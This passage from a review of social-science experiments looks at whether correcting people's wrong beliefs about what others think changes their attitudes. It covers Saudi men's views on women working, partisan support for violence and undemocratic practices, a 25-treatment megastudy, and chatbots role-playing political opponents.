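| Wife had applied for a job outside the home | 5.8% | 16.2% |
| Wife had interviewed for one | 1.1% | 5.8% |
| Wife worked outside the home | 7.4% | 9.4% |
| Average guess of how many neighbours approve | 43.9% | 56.6% |

All the differences are statistically significant except the one in employment. The follow-up covered 381 men, so the percentages represent small numbers of wives. In the corrected group, 31 wives had applied for jobs, against 11 in the control group, while 11 against 2 had interviewed and 18 against 14 were working. The husbands, not their wives, reported these outcomes. The experiment is good evidence that the correction led more wives to look for work, but not that more of them found it. It also can't separate the effect of the changed beliefs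 from the effect of the job service, which sent its members weekly lists of vacancies.

The change in the men's estimates lasted for months, but it was only partial. Men who saw the real figure still thought just 57% of their neighbours approved.

If the correction worked by removing a mistaken fear of disapproval, it should have increased sign-ups only among men who had underestimated approval. Sign-ups rose from 21% to 34% among men who had guessed correctly or too low. Among men who had guessed too high, they went from 31% to 28%, which is not a reliable change. These results fit the explanation, but the difference between the two groups' responses was not statistically significant.

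Some men may have claimed to approve of women working because they thought they should. To check this, Bursztyn and colleagues surveyed about 1,500 married men across the country and questioned half of them indirectly, with the same counting method that researchers used on the congressional aides. These men reported only how many positions on a list they supported, so nobody could know any one man's view of women working. The estimated approval rate was 80% with this method and 82% with direct questions.

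The researchers also worked with a Saudi survey company that was hiring for a one-day job. The company offered about 300 women a choice between making survey calls from home and interviewing people in shopping malls for 20% more pay. It told some of them, chosen at random, that 82% of young married men approved of women working outside the home. About 33% of the women who heard this chose the malls, and 26% turned up for the job there, compared with 18% and 15% of the other women. The turnout figures come from the company's records rather than the women's own reports.

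Most of the men in the Riyadh sessions already approved of women working, so the correction gave them a reason to act on an opinion they had kept quiet. In another survey, many men said they rarely discussed the subject with male friends and relatives, and these men misjudged other men's views far more than those who discussed it often.

The 87% figure also concerns a narrow question. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* reports a survey of students at King Saud University in Riyadh, who also underestimated support for women's work. But the pattern was markedly different for questions about how women's work affects the family. A man who knows that his neighbours would allow women to work may not know what they think of working mothers.

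### Effects on estimates and on conduct

The Saudi study is one of many in the review by Bursztyn and Yang that tried to change people's estimates. In all but one of the papers, estimates moved in the intended direction. In about 40% of the studies, they moved at least halfway to the truth, and the average estimate never went past it. Most wrong estimates are therefore easy to change, at least for a while.

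Bursztyn and Yang compare effects on conduct using the persuasion rate, which is the share of people who acted because of the information, out of those who would not have acted without it. In the Saudi study, 76.5% of the men who saw no figure did not sign their wives up, and seeing the figure raised sign-ups by 8.5 percentage points. The rate is therefore 8.5/76.5, or 11%. The same calculation gives 11% for job applications, 5% for interviews and 2% for employment, so the effect shrinks as the outcome depends more on employers.

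Persuasion rates across the studies ranged from 0% to 50%, and about a third were above 10%. Nearly all of these higher rates come from studies that measured behavior immediately after the correction. Studies that measured it later often found moderate or near-zero rates. Delay may not be the only reason, since the studies with later measurements were more often about politics.

Bursztyn and Yang suggest that a correction may remove one reason for an attitude without changing the attitude. For example, someone who dislikes immigrants and learns that they commit fewer crimes than expected may start to say that immigrants take people's jobs.

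The form of a correction may also matter. Six studies used anecdotes, training or personal experience instead of statistics, and they produced three of the five largest changes in estimates. Their advantage was clearest when researchers measured the estimates later. But there were only six of these studies, and they differed from the rest in many other ways.

### Corrections between parties

The men in Saudi Arabia learned about people like themselves. Correcting people's beliefs about an opposing party is expected to work for a different reason. If people relax their own standards in self-defence because they expect opponents to cheat, learning that opponents mostly support the rules should make them more willing to follow the rules, even if they like their opponents no better.

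*Misperceptions, Competition, and Support for Democracy* (Druckman, 2022) describes two experiments that corrected people's beliefs about their political opponents. Mernyk and colleagues (2022) found that party supporters overestimated their opponents' average support for political violence by 245% to 442%, partly because the true averages were low. When participants saw the real figures, their own support for violence fell by 29% to 44%. Braley and colleagues found that people thought their opponents would probably violate more than five of seven democratic norms, when the real average was about 1.35. Seeing the real answers reduced people's own willingness to violate the norms by a quarter.

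Other corrections have improved feelings toward opponents. According to *Partisan animosity through the lens of blame*, Ahler and Sood reduced hostility between the parties by correcting beliefs about who belongs to them, such as the belief that a third of Democrats are gay. In *Overestimation of Opponents' Immorality Fuels Political Divide*, Puryear studied 202 students and local residents in the south-eastern United States. Those who learned that an opponent condemned basic moral wrongs were less likely to dehumanise that person, and slightly more interested in joining a cross-party organisation. In a much more violent conflict, Jewish and Arab citizens who learned that the other group overwhelmingly opposed violence became more opposed to it themselves, according to *Intergroup Meta-Respect Perceptions in a Context of Conflict*.

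In all these experiments, nobody disputed the correction. Politicians would have good reason to dispute it, so Druckman tested what happens when they do. In July 2022, 1,384 Democrats and Republicans estimated their opponents' support for partisan violence and for undemocratic practices, such as ignoring the rulings of judges from the other party. Some then saw a table that compared their estimates with opponents' real answers. Finally, all participants reported their own support.

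A third group saw the table with a warning that polls can be unreliable and had performed badly in 2020. A fourth saw it with contrary evidence, such as a study in which few voters put democracy above party loyalty. The table below gives people's own average support, on scales from 0 to 100.

| What people saw | Support for violence | Support for undemocratic practices |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 14.9 | 27.9 |
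| Correction | 9.0 | 18.0 |
| Correction and warning about polls | 14.5 | 26.1 |
| Correction and contrary evidence | 12.8 | 24.4 |

The correction alone reduced support for violence by 40% and support for undemocratic practices by 35%. The warning about polls removed nearly all of both effects. Contrary evidence removed about two-thirds of each, and the remaining effect was barely statistically significant for undemocratic practices and not significant for violence.

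The people who ignored the correction may have had good reason to, since polls had performed badly in 2020 and it is sensible to give less weight to a doubtful source. The experiment shows that a short paragraph casting doubt on the polls can be enough to undo the correction's effect, and in an election campaign someone will usually raise such doubts.

The experiment also gives some evidence that people can change their estimates without changing their own attitudes. Everyone answered the questions about violence before those about undemocratic practices. People who had already seen the correction about violence gave lower estimates of opponents' support for undemocratic practices, about 49 points compared with 58 for people who had seen no correction. Those who had also read the warning about polls gave lower estimates too, but their own support for undemocratic practices hardly changed.

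### A comparison of 25 treatments

In *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity*, Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and many co-authors (2024) compared corrections with other approaches. They asked researchers and non-profit workers for ideas, received 252, and tested 25 on 32,059 Democrats and Republicans. All participants then answered the same questions on scales from 0 to 100.

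Dislike of the other party was the easiest outcome to change. Of the 25 treatments, 23 reduced it, and the average reduction across all 25 was 5 points. The treatments also made participants slightly more generous when dividing 50 cents with a stranger from the other party, raising the average gift from 17.6 cents to 19.8. But the treatments that worked best did not correct people's estimates of what others believe. A video of British people getting on well despite their political differences reduced dislike by 10.5 points, while a chatbot that showed people how far apart the parties actually were on policy reduced it by only 3.3.

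Corrections did better at changing attitudes to democracy. Only six treatments reduced support for undemocratic practices, and the most effective was a correction based on Braley and colleagues' approach. Participants guessed how much their opponents supported undemocratic acts and then learned that few did. Their own support fell by 5.8 points, from about 26.5. Five treatments reduced support for violence. The most effective was a video of Democrats and Republicans discovering that they had misjudged each other, which lowered it by 2.8 points, from 10.8.

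One correction instead increased participants' support for undemocratic practices. It told them that their opponents would not accept disasters, such as large numbers of Covid-19 deaths, in exchange for a better chance of winning the next election.

About two weeks later, Voelkel and colleagues questioned 8,644 of the participants again. The treatments that had worked kept about 32% of their effect on dislike of the other party, 53% of their effect on support for violence, and 7% of their effect on support for undemocratic practices. Only one of the ten effects they retested on violence and undemocratic practices was still significant.

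The megastudy also shows that dislike and democratic attitudes can change separately. Treatments that reduced dislike more were only slightly more likely to reduce support for undemocratic practices (a correlation of .25 across treatments), and no more likely to reduce support for violence (−.02). Academics and practitioners who forecast the results expected correlations of about .5.

### Unstable estimates and missing effects

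Dias, Aarslew and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correcting misperceptions of partisan opponents is not effective at treating democratic ills* that beliefs about opponents are too weak to matter much. They surveyed 9,810 party supporters between autumn 2022 and autumn 2023. According to *Correcting misperceptions of opposing party won't reduce polarization, study finds* (2024), a summary from the journal's publisher, people's estimates of how much opponents supported violence or undemocratic practices often moved by 16 to 23 points between surveys, but their hostility toward opponents stayed fairly stable.

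Dias and colleagues conclude that such changeable beliefs are unlikely to be an important cause of steady hostility, and that for many people ordinary fluctuation would outweigh the effect of a correction within a month.

Some of the movement may come from people struggling to put a vague impression into numbers. If a person's belief never changes, but each answer misses it by a random amount with a standard deviation of 15 points, two answers will differ by about 17 points on average. Someone who is sure that opponents are dangerous might say 55 in one survey and 75 in the next. The instability is therefore strong evidence that the individual numbers are imprecise, but weaker evidence that people have no settled view of their opponents.

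Dias and colleagues also tested whether people's estimates of their opponents affect their political attitudes. They combined 67 statistical tests from 12 earlier studies and concluded that the evidence that corrections work was weak. They then ran new experiments with 2,846 people, changing what participants believed about opponents' demographic make-up, policy views and support for undemocratic practices. These changes had no consistent effect on participants' dislike of opponents, support for violence or support for undemocratic practices.

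Some participants saw false statistics that made their opponents look worse than the participants had thought. They raised their estimates accordingly, but their own attitudes did not get worse. This test is useful because it doesn't depend on people being willing to think better of their opponents. If negative beliefs about the other party cause hostility, making those beliefs worse should have increased it.

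The experiments were too small to rule out modest effects. If about 950 people took part in each of three experiments, half of them in a comparison group, the experiments could easily have missed a difference of less than about 4 points in support for undemocratic practices. Most of the megastudy's successful corrections had effects smaller than that. A drop of 10 points, like the one in Druckman's experiment, would almost certainly have been detected.

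The effects on feelings are also modest. *Why Depolarization is Hard* (2025) pooled results for 77 treatments, many of which were not corrections, from 25 published studies. On average, the treatments reduced dislike of the other party by 5.4 points on a 101-point scale, and the effect faded within two weeks. In two large experiments, giving people several treatments in one sitting or repeating treatments over time did not make the effects much larger or longer-lasting.

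### Charts of what opponents think

Most corrections give people only an average. In *Correcting Misperceptions at a Glance*, Markant, Sah and colleagues (2025) tested whether showing the full range of opinion works better. They asked 483 Democrats and Republicans Druckman's questions and took opponents' real answers from his survey. Participants marked their estimates of those answers on a scale and then saw one of four charts. The comparison group saw only its own estimates. The table shows how much lower participants' own support was in the other groups than in the comparison group, as estimated by the researchers' statistical model.

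| Chart | Support for violence | Support for undemocratic practices |
|---|---|---|
| Average only | −2.6 points | −3.1 points |
| Average and a bar covering 75% of opponents | −1.3 points | −2.0 points |
| Average and a dot for every opponent surveyed | −4.3 points | −5.7 points |

The researchers had expected any display of the range to weaken the correction, but the chart with a dot for every person worked best. That chart lets people see that supporters of violence exist but are few, so they don't have to deny the examples they know from the news. The bar may have failed because it ran from zero to a fairly high value without showing that most answers were near zero.

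The results are less certain than they appear in the table. In simpler tests without the model, the only significant difference was on undemocratic practices, between the dots and no correction. Showing the average alone had about a third of the effect on undemocratic practices that Druckman had found with the same survey data.

The charts made people's estimates more accurate. On some of the questions, participants' estimates of opponents' average support for undemocratic practices fell by 38 points, to within about a point of the truth. Their estimates of support for violence fell by 13 points but were still 17 points too high. The questions asked after the charts tested whether people could recall them, so the answers don't show what people believed. Markant and colleagues also found that the people with the largest errors trusted the data least, so they may be the most likely to dismiss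 a correction.

### Conversations with an AI posing as an opponent

Talking to real opponents would teach people more than a chart, but many people avoid it. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) used five studies, with 3,960 American party supporters in total, to test whether an AI chatbot could take the opponent's place.

In one study, 608 people repeatedly chose between a three-minute conversation about immigration with an opponent and a period of thinking about their own death. On average, they found the conversation as unpleasant as 9.7 minutes of thinking about death if the opponent was a person, and 5.1 minutes if it was a chatbot.

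In another study, 500 people estimated how a typical political opponent would answer six questions about buying environmentally friendly products, on a scale from 1 to 5. They then spent ten minutes asking a chatbot, instructed to answer as a typical opponent, about environmental policy. Real Republicans averaged 3.7, on the favourable side of the scale, but Democrats had placed them on the opposed side. The Republican chatbot averaged 3.1, which was less favourable than real Republicans but closer to them than Democrats' estimates were. After the conversation, participants' estimates were more accurate by an average of 0.39 points.

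A chatbot of this kind can therefore correct people only if their initial estimates are less accurate than its answers. The Democratic chatbot was also too extreme, and Republicans' average estimate of Democrats was already closer to the truth than the chatbot's answers. Republicans' individual estimates still improved a little, perhaps because they were further off than the average, in which their errors partly cancelled out. This study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement might have come from answering the same questions twice.

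The evidence for an effect on feelings is stronger. Democrats who talked to a Republican chatbot rated Republicans at 29 out of 100 for warmth, compared with 17 among those who had discussed cats and dogs with a chatbot or played a computer game. In a later study, the conversation raised warmth by about 10 points. A week later, the increase was only 1 point and not statistically significant. The two studies combined showed a small lasting effect.

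Lira Luttges and colleagues also measured behavior. After five minutes with a chatbot, 1,069 people chose between talking with a real opponent for three minutes and thinking about death for three minutes, and then had to do what they had chosen. Of those who had talked to a chatbot posing as an opponent, 67% chose the real conversation, compared with 61% of those who had discussed cats and dogs. The difference is small, but it concerns a real decision to do something many people avoid. People also made the choice minutes after the treatment, when most effects of this kind are strongest.

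### The case for corrections

Defenders of corrections can reply that much of the evidence against them concerns the wrong outcome. The 2025 meta-analysis measured dislike, but according to the self-defence argument, corrections should change people's willingness to break the rules, whether or not they come to like their opponents. In the megastudy, which tested 25 treatments on a very large sample, a correction had the largest effect on that outcome. Lempinen (2024), in *In a time of bitter polarization, Berkeley researchers find a promising solution*, describes the approach as more effective than the others in the megastudy. This is true for support for undemocratic practices and violence, but corrections reduced dislike much less than the best treatments did.

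They can also say that fading effects don't show that the beliefs are unimportant. A treatment that lasts a few minutes competes with everything people read and hear about the other party for the rest of the month. Voelkel and colleagues say they wanted to learn which influences matter, not to find a single online treatment that would produce large and lasting change. *Why Depolarization is Hard* doubts that such treatments are a remedy but agrees that they are useful for learning which influences matter.

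This reply explains why effects fade, but not why Dias and colleagues found no consistent effect even right after changing people's estimates. Taken together, the experiments suggest that beliefs about opponents probably have a small influence on support for breaking democratic rules, which appears in some studies but not others. There is even less evidence about behavior. Few of the experiments measured it, and those that did recorded small acts such as sharing 50 cents or agreeing to a short conversation.

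Corrections might do more if they were about people's own side, as they were in Saudi Arabia, where men had reason to care what their neighbours thought of them. Democrats may not mind what Republicans think. *Polarization in multidisciplinary perspective* describes three studies by You and Lee, who found that people feel more pressure from their own party to hate the other side than most of its members want. Correcting this misperception reduced both dislike of opponents and support for violence. One of the three studies was a pilot, and the outcomes were again attitudes, so it is still unclear whether the effects last or change what people do.
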